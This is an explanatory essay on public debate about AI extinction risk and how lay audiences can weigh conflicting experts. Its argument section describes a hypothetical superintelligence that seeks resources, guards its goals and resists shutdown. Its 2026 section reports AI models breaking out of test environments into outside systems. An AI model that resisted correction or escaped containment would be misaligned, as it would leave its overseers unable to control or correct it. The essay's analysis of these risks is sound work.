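# Public debate about AI extinction risk: whether it can inform decisions, and how audiences weigh what they hear

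## The claim of extinction risk and how it reached the public

AI extinction risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. Scholars have discussed the idea since at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that improves its own intelligence. Since 2023, scientists, company heads and resigning employees have argued about it publicly in open letters, on podcasts, at live debates and on social media. Most of their listeners are a lay audience, meaning people with no professional expertise in AI, and the experts they hear contradict one another. The size of the risk is still disputed, but researchers can study how the public debate affects the people who follow it, and whether it helps governments and companies decide how fast to build the technology and under what rules.

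### The argument and the doubts

The claim mostly concerns AI systems more capable than any that exist now, which would outdo humans at nearly all mental work ("superintelligence"). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning in five steps, none of which requires the machine to be malicious. First, it is hard to specify exactly what one wants from a machine, as King Midas learned when his wish turned his food to gold. Second, whatever goal the machine ends up with, certain intermediate aims will serve it, such as staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping its goal from being altered; philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Third, a machine that can do AI research may improve itself, and each improvement may speed up the next. Fourth, when people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to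 shut it down, it has a reason to resist them. Fifth, if by then it plans, persuades and finds security holes far better than they do, it will probably win. In another route to extinction, people use AI to make a pathogen or a chemical weapon.

Critics object to different parts of the case for extinction risk. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, calls the scenario very unlikely and does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argues that today's language models are heading for a technological dead end, in which case they could not be the starting point for self-improvement. Others think people could switch off a misbehaving system. In Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article, Heidy Khlaaf of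 the AI Now Institute objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. The researcher Timnit Gebru and Nick Clegg, formerly of Meta, advance the distraction hypothesis, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI causes now. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that extinction talk leads to hype and investment, a causal link this hypothesis often includes. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry more simply. The distraction hypothesis is about attention, so it could be true even if extinction were likely.

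Many writers use "existential risk" to mean extinction risk, but the term is broader. It also covers any similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, such as an irreversible dystopia. A survey question that combines extinction with these other outcomes therefore does not yield a separate figure for extinction.

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives the extremes among well-known researchers as 99 percent for Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero for LeCun. The five-step argument helps explain how estimates can differ so widely. If someone gives each step a 90 percent chance of holding, provided the earlier ones held, the whole chain has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. At 70 percent a step, the result is about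 17 percent, and at 30 percent a step, about 0.2 percent. This calculation covers only one route to catastrophe, so a person's full P(doom) could be higher. The figures people quote also refer to different things. Yampolskiy's figure is for existential catastrophe, with no date attached, whereas Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

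### From a film review to a hundred million views

An early warning that reached a wide readership was *Stephen Hawking*, an article in the newspaper The Independent by Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014). It used the release of the Hollywood film *Transcendence* to argue that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was "potentially our worst mistake in history". Three of the four writers were physicists, and only Stuart Russell worked on AI. That December, an interviewer asked Hawking about the new software he used to speak, and he replied that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He argued that such a machine would redesign itself ever faster and that biological evolution is too slow to keep up, in remarks quoted at more length in Space Daily's *Hawking warns AI could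 spell end of human race* (2014).

The subject became a news story in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. In the text that Longterm Wiki reproduces, the signatories ask about propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might replace humans before "loss of control of our civilization", rather than leading with extinction. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies much of modern AI, left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton had believed general AI was decades away and was now shortening his estimate.

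On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not. On the page for the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the organisers explain that they kept it short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, which can be difficult. The statement immediately met with suspicion because several signatories were selling the technology they warned about. The Los Angeles Times used the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) to ask whether it was all a marketing ploy.

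In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect everyone on Earth to die if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. A month later the Future of Life Institute made a new demand, to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* lists Prince Harry and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signers, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* puts their number above 50,000.

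The next large letter came from inside the companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI software. On 28 July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and it did not use the word "extinction". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says he believes the vagueness was deliberate and right, because a blunter text would have lost signatures. Soares called it soft-pedalling. On either view, the number of people who sign a letter depends partly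 on how little it commits them to.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on the social network X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Lichtenberg gives the same number as views, which is the safer description because one person can account for several views. The count had passed 150 million by 10 September, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

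Scientists still disagree about what the summer's break-outs mean. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee how companies contain such AI systems. LeCun did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mostly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential risk, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

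### Three things a decision-maker might take from the debate

The debate might affect an official's decision about whether to limit the training of stronger AI systems in three ways. It might give her evidence about how large the risk is, show her which risks people will accept and for what benefit, or put pressure on her by making the issue one she cannot ignore. These are easy to confuse. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 press release, for instance, put a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future next to the names of the scientists, as though each supported the other. The October 2025 statement distinguished them more carefully, with scientific consensus and public buy-in as separate requirements.

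Posts about three resignations over safety drew very different numbers of views. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million, by Lichtenberg's figures. Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew roughly 1 million, and Coxon's drew over 100 million. Reach does not measure danger, which is unlikely to have shrunk by five sixths in under two years and then grown a hundredfold by the autumn. Lichtenberg points to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep meeting it. A cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so the view count doesn't show whether this warning is true.

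The situation had changed by September, because both OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted to models breaking out of tests. But the break-outs themselves are the evidence, and the official can examine them without knowing how many people read Coxon. His posts are still good evidence that people inside the companies are sincerely afraid, though weaker evidence that they are right to be. He told Axios that he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, and Hubinger and other colleagues publicly agreed with him, which makes the marketing theory harder to believe in his case.

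The episode certainly created pressure. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". But he could not have learned from the episode what his voters would give up to reduce that risk.

Polls on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, provide some evidence of what people will accept. Reuters/Ipsos found that 64 percent of respondents did not think it was good to build them rapidly, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov both found that at least 71 percent opposed having one nearby, which is more opposition than nuclear plants meet. An official can learn from these polls that many people will not accept higher electricity bills in exchange for faster AI, but not how likely extinction is. Similarly, the greater opposition to data centres does not show that they are more likely than nuclear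 plants to kill people nearby. The polls also illustrate salience, which is how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues, rather than what they believe about it. A person may think it quite possible that AI will end humanity and still vote based on electricity prices.

Even a reliable figure for the risk would not settle whether to accept it. Soares writes that experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. The comparison is persuasive partly because people know roughly what a bridge is worth and can usually take another route. An OpenAI employee who signed the July letter under the name viemccoy also fears the tail risks, but opposes stopping because he hopes AI will help eliminate death and disease. He and Soares could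 agree on the probability and still disagree about whether to accept the risk. Voters could disagree in the same way, so finding out what they think about that trade-off requires asking them.

### How researchers test what a message does

The simplest way to test whether a talk, video or text changes people's views is a before-and-after design, in which the same people answer the same question before and after it, with no comparison group. Suppose 40 percent of an audience think AI could cause extinction before a talk and 55 percent think so afterward. The speaker may have persuaded people, but the change could also come from spending an hour thinking about the subject or from hearing the question twice.

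A randomised experiment deals with this by assigning people to messages at random. If a comparison group that read something unrelated also moved, from 40 to 48 percent, the message accounts for 7 of the 15 points. Field used both designs in one survey of AI experts. Respondents rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", then read one of four passages, chosen at random by software, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings. The fourth was a WIRED article on AI that mentions neither human-level AI nor existential risk, so the shift among its readers shows how far opinions move without an argument for alarm.

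Randomisation does not fully remove demand effects, which are changes in answers that arise because respondents guess what the researcher or speaker wants to hear. Field told all his respondents that they would read about AI safety, so any effect of that hint was the same in every group and cancels out when the groups are compared. But a vivid warning gives away more about the expected answer than a plain news story does, and the effect of that difference remains in the comparison.

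Self-selection bias arises when the people measured chose to attend, watch, comment or reply. Field wrote to 1,090 people and 111 responded. Random assignment made his four groups, each with fewer than 30 people, comparable with one another, but it could not make them resemble the nine in ten who never replied. Open letters are even more prone to this bias. The July letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it. An earlier count by Andrew Trask, who took staff numbers from LinkedIn, put the signatories at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, so a missing name may mean that someone disagreed or only that nobody asked them to sign.

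## Theory: how a non-expert could judge between experts

A listener who hears Bengio warn of extinction and LeCun dismiss the warning cannot redo their research to find out who is right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman named this the novice/2-expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether people who lack the time or ability to become experts can still have good reason to trust one expert more than the other. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that such trust is necessarily blind because laypeople don't have the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that they can lack those reasons and still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better. Jurors can similarly judge between two eyewitnesses by finding out who was at the scene and whose eyesight is good.

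Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence a novice could use to judge between experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. Some philosophers have since objected that it takes expertise to use these well. A novice may not know, for example, which credential is relevant or whether a rebuttal works. Goldman claims only that such evidence sometimes helps, and all five kinds are hard to apply to AI extinction.

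### Arguments, credentials and motives

An expert's case usually mixes statements that outsiders can check with statements they can't, which Goldman calls exoteric and esoteric. Outsiders can check that OpenAI disclosed a break-out, but not whether a training method that works on today's models will still work on a far more capable one. The argument for extinction risk relies heavily on esoteric claims like the second. Goldman therefore recommends using arguments as indirect evidence of expertise. If one speaker answers every objection and the other repeatedly has no answer, the listener may infer that the first knows more, even without being able to judge the answers. Speed and fluency are much weaker signs, because trained debaters and coached witnesses have them too.

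In the AI debate, each camp accuses the other of failing to answer. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects these complaints, while arguing that the two camps are partly a stereotype. Researchers who concentrate on present harms say the other side does not describe how AI would cause extinction and assigns probabilities without evidence. Researchers who fear extinction say their critics offer words like "fearmongering" instead of arguments. A novice can check these complaints more easily than the technical claims, since it takes little training to notice that a question went unanswered. Written exchanges are better for this than live debates, where a speaker may run out of time to answer.

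Credentials help less in this debate than in medicine. Bengio and LeCun both hold the Turing Award, so a novice can't use the prize to choose between them. The award also recognizes work in computing, while a forecast of extinction depends on security, biology and politics as well. No institution certifies expertise across all these fields. Credentials can still give a novice a reason to take both men more seriously than someone who is confident but has no credentials.

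The test of interests works best when only one of the two experts has something to gain. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. With AI, it is hard to find anyone without a stake. A company head who warns of extinction makes the product sound powerful, and one who denies the danger may hope for lighter regulation. Safety researchers need funders to take the risk seriously, while researchers on present harms compete with them for money and attention. Statements against a speaker's own interest, like Coxon's, are more informative, but Coxon could still share a bias with everyone he worked with. Goldman considers biases shared across a whole field more serious than financial ones because novices have more trouble detecting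 them.

### A forecast with no track record

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could not tell whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, even a novice who knows no astronomy can see that she has expertise. Novices cannot check a forecast of human extinction this way. If it comes true, nobody will be left to confirm it, and if it has no date, like Yampolskiy's 99 percent forecast, there is no point at which they can conclude it was wrong.

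Non-experts cannot use past frequencies instead to estimate the extinction risk from superintelligent machines. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, estimate the risk of natural extinction with Laplace's law of succession. If an event has not happened in n trials, the law puts its probability in the next trial at 1/(n + 2). Humanity has survived natural risks for the past 100 centuries, so the risk for the next century is 1/102, or about 1 percent, which they treat as an upper limit. There have been no trials with superintelligent machines, so n = 0 and the law gives one half. That is just the assumption the law starts from, and it would give the same answer for any event that nobody has had a chance to observe.

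The best remaining option is to compare how well experts predict nearer events. Novices will be able to check LeCun's claim that language models are heading for a dead end. Someone who expects extinction can also say what AI systems should be able to do in two years if the argument is right. Such a prediction helps to choose between experts only if they disagreed about it beforehand. Scientists disagree about what the break-outs of 2026 mean, so the incidents count in an expert's favor only if that expert predicted them and the other side predicted otherwise. Even then, an expert who forecasts AI capabilities well may be bad at forecasting how AI will affect people.

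### Why counting heads misleads

A novice who cannot choose between two experts might ask how many others agree with each. Goldman gives the counterexample of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion, even if there are a thousand of them.

He shows this with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on a claim by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an expert would endorse a claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. The ratio is 2, so her endorsement raises a prior of 10 percent (odds of 1 to 9) to 18 percent (2 to 9). A second expert who is equally reliable and judges independently doubles the odds again, to 4 to 9, or 31 percent. But if the second expert goes along with the first 80 percent of the time, whether the first is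 right or wrong, his ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 18 percent.

Most experts are neither fully independent nor blind followers. A standard statistical formula describes the cases in between. Suppose n experts estimate a risk, their errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The average of their estimates then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting these equal gives

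m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the correlation r between experts is 0.5, 100 experts count as about 2 independent ones (100/50.5), and if r is 0.2, they count as about 5 (100/20.8). Adding more experts hardly helps, because m, the equivalent number of independent experts, can never exceed 1/r. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.05 count as about 7, more than the hundred in either case. This agrees with Goldman's conclusion that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

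These values of r are only illustrations, but there are reasons to doubt that the real value is close to zero. Bristow and colleagues report the criticism that people who worry about extinction come mostly from a few elite institutions and similar backgrounds. Sceptics can also share teachers and assumptions. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice should treat experts' opinions as independent unless there is evidence to the contrary. Goldman answered that two people in a field who never influenced each other may still have taken their views from the same third person.

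The formula is about shared errors, so it gives no reason to discount experts who agree because they have each seen good evidence. An expert who hears a colleague's argument, tries to refute it and fails also adds some evidence. The 2023 statement on extinction is therefore better evidence if its signatories examined the argument for themselves than if many of them trusted Hinton, but we can't tell which they did from their signatures alone.

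### Why hearing a warning may tell little

Most people hear only from the experts whom editors, podcast hosts and debate organisers choose. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the extinction risk is high. If it is high, the media will feature an alarmed expert with probability 0.9. If it is low, they will still do so with probability 0.8, because some expert is always alarmed and alarm attracts an audience. The listener then hears an alarmed expert. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the risk is high is

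(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.09/0.81 ≈ 11.1 percent.

The expert may be honest and well qualified, but the listener has learned almost nothing from the fact that such a person appeared. If the media would feature an alarmed expert with probability only 0.1 when the risk was low, the same appearance would raise the estimate to 50 percent. The same calculation applies to reassurance, since a company that wants an expert to call its product safe can probably find one whether or not the product is safe.

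Listening can still be useful, because the calculation covers only the fact that someone gave a warning. The speaker may also offer an argument or a document that the listener can assess. Surveys of researchers can help too, since they try to find out what experts think without selecting them for their views.

Publicity can also affect which experts the public has to choose from. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that media reports had relied on sensational science fiction, and that this had deterred some academics from the subject. If so, sensational coverage may have left the public with too few careful warnings.

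### Fame and charismatic authority

The sociologist Max Weber distinguished three grounds on which people accept authority: law, tradition and charisma. They may obey a judge because legal rules give her office its powers, or a king because his family has always ruled. They may follow a prophet or a war hero because they believe he has exceptional qualities. Weber thought charismatic authority was unstable, because the leader has to keep proving those qualities and may lose followers if he fails to.

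Fame can give an expert this sort of authority and make Goldman's tests seem unnecessary. Goldman uses the term "reputational" experts for people who are widely believed to be experts, whether or not they are. Hawking's reputation came from physics, yet his warning about AI reached far more people than those of most AI researchers. Admirers may mistake success in one field for a track record in another, or a large following for agreement among experts. A confident manner is a particularly unreliable sign of expertise where people can profit from having one. The legal scholar Scott Brewer, whom Goldman cites, made this point about expert witnesses in court, and it seems to apply to podcasts too.

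Fame can still be some evidence of competence, as it is for Hinton, who is famous because of his work on AI. A famous person can also get others to examine a neglected subject, and they can then rely on better evidence than that person's fame. Experiments can test whether charismatic speakers persuade audiences more.

### How a warning grows or shrinks as it spreads

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why hazards that technical experts consider minor sometimes cause great alarm, while serious ones such as indoor radon attract little interest. It compares society to a chain of transmitters. A scientist, newspaper, campaign group or friend receives a signal about a risk, keeps some parts, drops others, interprets the result and passes it on, which can amplify or weaken the signal. People then respond, perhaps by protesting or demanding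 new rules, and others treat those responses as further signals. The researchers thought the radiation released in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone, but the industry faced stricter regulation and greater public opposition afterwards.

Kasperson and colleagues expected four features of information to matter: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what it symbolises. Disputes are especially relevant to AI. In their account, debates among experts tend to make the public less sure of the facts and less trusting of official spokespeople, and people who already fear the risk are likely to become more concerned. A debate meant to reassure people could therefore have the opposite effect. Coxon's resignation also closely fits one of the events they list that people may read as signs of something worse. When regulators or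 company officials resign on grounds of conscience, it can suggest that the managers are hiding the risks.

There is some evidence for the theory, which its creators called a "fledgling" framework. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a study by Moussaid and colleagues in which people passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain, and the perceived risk grew as they did. *Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, concludes that amplification substantially shaped the events' social and economic impacts. It was also systematically related to characteristics of the risks themselves, so public alarm is not simply arbitrary.

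Kasperson and colleagues think public reactions can correct technical assessments that leave out matters such as fairness and trust. They deny that there is a "true" risk which society distorts. This is their reply to the objection that "amplification" assumes the experts have the correct figure and the public exaggerates it. The reply is good for a nuclear accident, where lost trust is part of the harm, but less convincing for extinction. Public reaction may change the chance that AI kills everyone, for example by slowing its development, but the amount of talk, like Coxon's view count, does not measure that chance.

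### The case for public debate, and a Habermasian criticism

Deliberative theorists value public debate for more than its effect on people's beliefs. For the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a decision gains legitimacy when the people it affects can reach agreement on it by exchanging reasons, without anyone relying on authority, bargaining or hidden aims. Officials who must defend a policy in public have to find reasons that others could accept, and outsiders may question assumptions that specialists share. One objection is that novices will follow whoever performs best. This is a serious problem for a televised debate, but less so when participants have time, balanced information and a chance to question the experts, all of which citizens' panels try to provide.

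Habermas holds that anyone contributing to a debate claims that what they say is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by the norms that apply. If one of these claims fails, listeners may treat the contribution as a strategic move rather than a reason. In 2024 a group of critics applied these standards to the argument that AI could cause human extinction and concluded that it falls short on all three.

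On truth, they argue that intelligence belongs to embodied beings who share a life with others, and that language models only calculate which words are likely to go together. The best reply is that the argument for extinction risk requires a machine that plans, persuades and finds security holes better than people do, whether or not it understands anything in this sense. People built chess programs that beat the best human players without first having to settle whether the programs understand chess.

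On sincerity, the critics point out that Sam Altman warned of existential risk while leading OpenAI, whose mission is to build the technology he warned about, and that the company lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI law. They accept that they cannot know what speakers believe, and that some probably mean what they say. A self-serving motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it does not make the claim false. Companies can also have selfish reasons to deny the risk.

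Their objection about rightness is that the argument draws on Western norms and on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, while AI already harms poorly paid workers in countries such as Kenya. But someone who cares only about people alive today can still object to something that would kill them all, including those workers.

The criticism is stronger against particular uses of the argument. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, addressed the United Nations, where he quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement and called it an "expert consensus". A list of people who agree cannot establish a consensus, because it leaves out those who don't. He also described AI development as a race that had already begun, which makes it harder to discuss whether to race at all. Bareis and Ackerl argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already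 shaping policy and locking in political choices. If they are right, that is a reason to have the debate early and to include people who doubt the story.

### Which questions belong to experts and which to citizens

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) argue that sociologists had rightly shown that people without scientific degrees can contribute to technical decisions, but had not said where this should stop. If everyone counts as an expert, expertise no longer means anything. Collins and Evans therefore propose separating the technical part of each decision from the political part. People with relevant specialist experience, with or without formal qualifications, contribute to the technical part, while everyone has a say in the political part as a citizen.

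For Collins and Evans, scientists who comment outside their specialism have no more authority than other citizens, so Hawking's views on AI belong in the political part of the debate. Someone without a degree who has spent years testing how AI systems escape controls could belong in the technical part. How likely a containment method is to fail is a technical question, but how much risk of catastrophe to accept in return for new medicines is a political one, on which Hinton's opinion should count the same as any other citizen's. Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise* argues that the final decision is always political, even with the best technical advice. It favours democracies that promote debate on technical matters and avoid both populism and rule by experts.

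Collins and Evans also explain why the AI dispute looks disorderly. The public usually hears about science after specialists have settled their arguments, so it expects them to agree. When a dispute becomes public early, people see scientists contradicting one another and changing their minds, which is normal but damages confidence. Governments often have to decide at this stage, because politics moves faster than scientific agreement. Certainty is a poor guide to who knows most, because scientists just outside a specialism hear a simplified version of the dispute and tend to become certain sooner than those within it.

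Collins and Evans's scheme is harder to apply to extinction risk than to physics, where they think it is fairly clear who the specialists are. Machine-learning engineers know how to train models but may know little about pathogens or how governments behave in a crisis. Splitting the question into parts helps, because each part has its own specialists, but somebody still has to combine their answers.

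Deciding which questions to put to the experts is also a political act. A government that asks only how to build superintelligence safely has already decided to build it. Collins and Evans admit that the boundary between technical and political questions is unclear, and propose starting with the clear cases. Whether a model is safe enough to release, for instance, is both a technical and a political question, but engineers can estimate how likely the model is to cause a disaster and leave others to decide whether that probability is low enough.

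## Field studies of the people who speak about AI safety

Before comparing how many experts are on each side, a novice needs to know how independently those experts formed their views. Some social scientists have looked into this by studying the people who made extinction risk a public subject. They ask what these people read, who funds them, how they find jobs and how they judge one another's work.

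### Forums, forecasts, prizes and careers

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, asked how the AI safety community developed and what keeps it going. Shazeda Ahmed had met some of its members as a graduate student at Berkeley. She and four colleagues at Princeton began the research in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was committing large sums through the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body. They started with the fund, then studied web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The fund dissolved after Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt that year, and Ahmed wondered whether the community would dissolve too. By 2024 it was bigger than ever, she told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

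Ahmed and her co-authors use an imagined student to show how someone might join the AI safety community. The student studies computer science, worries about the ethics of the subject, and finds a student group that reads books like *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. She then discovers forums where people debate how AI will shape humanity's future, decides to work on AI's risks, and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. By then she gets her reading, her career plan and her moral reasons for both from one community.

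Ahmed described the career advice in more detail in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. The website 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources it has), ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. It recommended AI safety partly because so few people worked on it, and it lists jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. Ahmed thinks AI safety is no longer neglected, since the field now has plenty of money.

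The forums select their contributors. *From paperclips to bombs* reports that 56.5 percent of members of LessWrong, one of the main forums, work in computing, 67.1 percent are atheists and 63.9 percent accept consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before accepting it. Members then vote posts up or down, and some members' votes count more. This probably improves the standard of argument. But if voters reward conclusions as well as reasoning, it also makes members more likely to make the same errors, and the opinions of a thousand members may then provide only as much evidence as those of a few independent judges.

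Forecasts, prizes and grants can spread the same ideas to people who never use the forums. A forecaster who predicts a date for human-level AI gives journalists a date to quote, and a prize gives outsiders a reason to work on a problem that the community has chosen. Some computer science professors used Future Fund money to buy out a semester's teaching, and Ahmed says they regarded it as just another grant, without asking what its donors believed. She also points to non-profits, think tanks and polling organisations that the community has set up, some of which produce surveys that reporters and officials cite.

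Ahmed and colleagues conclude that these activities reinforce one another and have merged several overlapping groups into one that combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge. Its members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so the researchers expect them to keep influencing the debate despite criticism.

This is better evidence of how ideas spread than of how many people hold them. A popular forum post shows what active voters like, and people who disagree may have stopped visiting. Interviews can correct some of this. A Princeton CITP seminar page also describes the team's second project, a study of how people who work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) do their jobs. Ahmed told Overthink that most of the people she had interviewed were "very earnest", and that some neither called themselves effective altruists nor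 believed in longtermism. That is some evidence against the idea that they warn of extinction only to sell something.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 experts in the field. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, but more of them opposed such standard views than the interviewer had expected. The sample is too small to show how common any view is. If 8 of 17 experts chosen at random held an opinion, the share in the whole field could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 69 percent, and interviewers rarely choose at random. A larger random sample would show how common each view is, but not which view is right. Similarly, an ethnographer who spent a year among astronomers could learn how they train students and settle arguments, but she would have to do some astronomy to find out whether an eclipse was coming.

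The critics have a community as well. Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday, edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who collected work on power in AI that had been hard to publish. Burrell told Hendrix that the contributors peer-reviewed one another's papers. Reviewers elsewhere had previously complained that some of the papers were too negative or generalised too much about people, which Metcalf took as pressure not to criticise the field. He may be right, but reviewers from outside the group might also have asked for evidence that its members didn't think to request. The same concern applies to safety researchers who mostly read one another's forum posts.

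### Is it an epistemic community?

Ahmed and her co-authors call the people they studied an "epistemic community", meaning a community with clearly defined shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Political scientists usually use a narrower definition that Peter Haas made standard in 1992. For Haas, an epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, tests of evidence and a policy aim, and who offer governments knowledge relevant to policy. His examples include the scientists who helped bring about the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals.

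The people who warn about AI fit the broader definition fairly well and the narrower one only in part. They share reading, forums and a habit of reasoning in probabilities, but they disagree on policy. Some want to halt development, while others work for the companies developing AI, and Ahmed describes the community as very divided over regulation. She adds that those who want to stop everything are not especially well funded, so not all the money she describes supports the most alarming message. It is also unclear whether they are recognised experts, because there are no agreed credentials.

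The label is a reason not to assume that the people who speak about AI safety reached their shared views independently, but it would not count against them even if it fit perfectly. The ozone scientists shared assumptions and lobbied governments, and they were right about the ozone layer.

Politicians have paid attention to the AI safety community's ideas. Hendrix recalls that at one of Senator Chuck Schumer's forums on AI, Schumer asked guests in turn for their p(doom). Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, cites a Senate working group's plan for AI, which had a section on guarding against risks, as a sign of the community's political relevance. But the plan made headlines for its focus on innovation, and senators could have written about risks without any help from effective altruists. To show influence, a researcher would need to trace a particular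 proposal from the community into a decision and rule out other ways it could have got there.

### The dispute over present harms

The 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause drew more than 30,000 signatures. Some researchers working to reduce AI's harm to society criticized the letter, arguing that it gave too much attention to speculative risks and ignored harms the industry was already causing, such as biased systems and poor treatment of workers. That year, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson asked in the journal Science, "AI safety on whose terms?" They argued that technical research alone cannot make AI safe, because the dangers also depend on the people and institutions that build and use it.

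Bristow and colleagues think the disagreement comes partly from different estimates of the risk. People who fear extinction generally expect that someone will eventually build machines nobody can control, while their critics consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The two sides also tend to have different values, so agreeing on the probabilities would not end the dispute. Those who fear extinction usually want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, whereas the critics tend to give priority to people who are already badly off.

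The distraction hypothesis adds the causal claim that, because legislators' time, research money and news coverage are limited, problems that already have workable remedies must wait when extinction takes a large share. Its proponents also think companies benefit, because rules written for hypothetical future machines don't cover today's products and because officials frightened of the technology turn to its makers for advice. Metcalf told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and he asked how many other views this crowds out.

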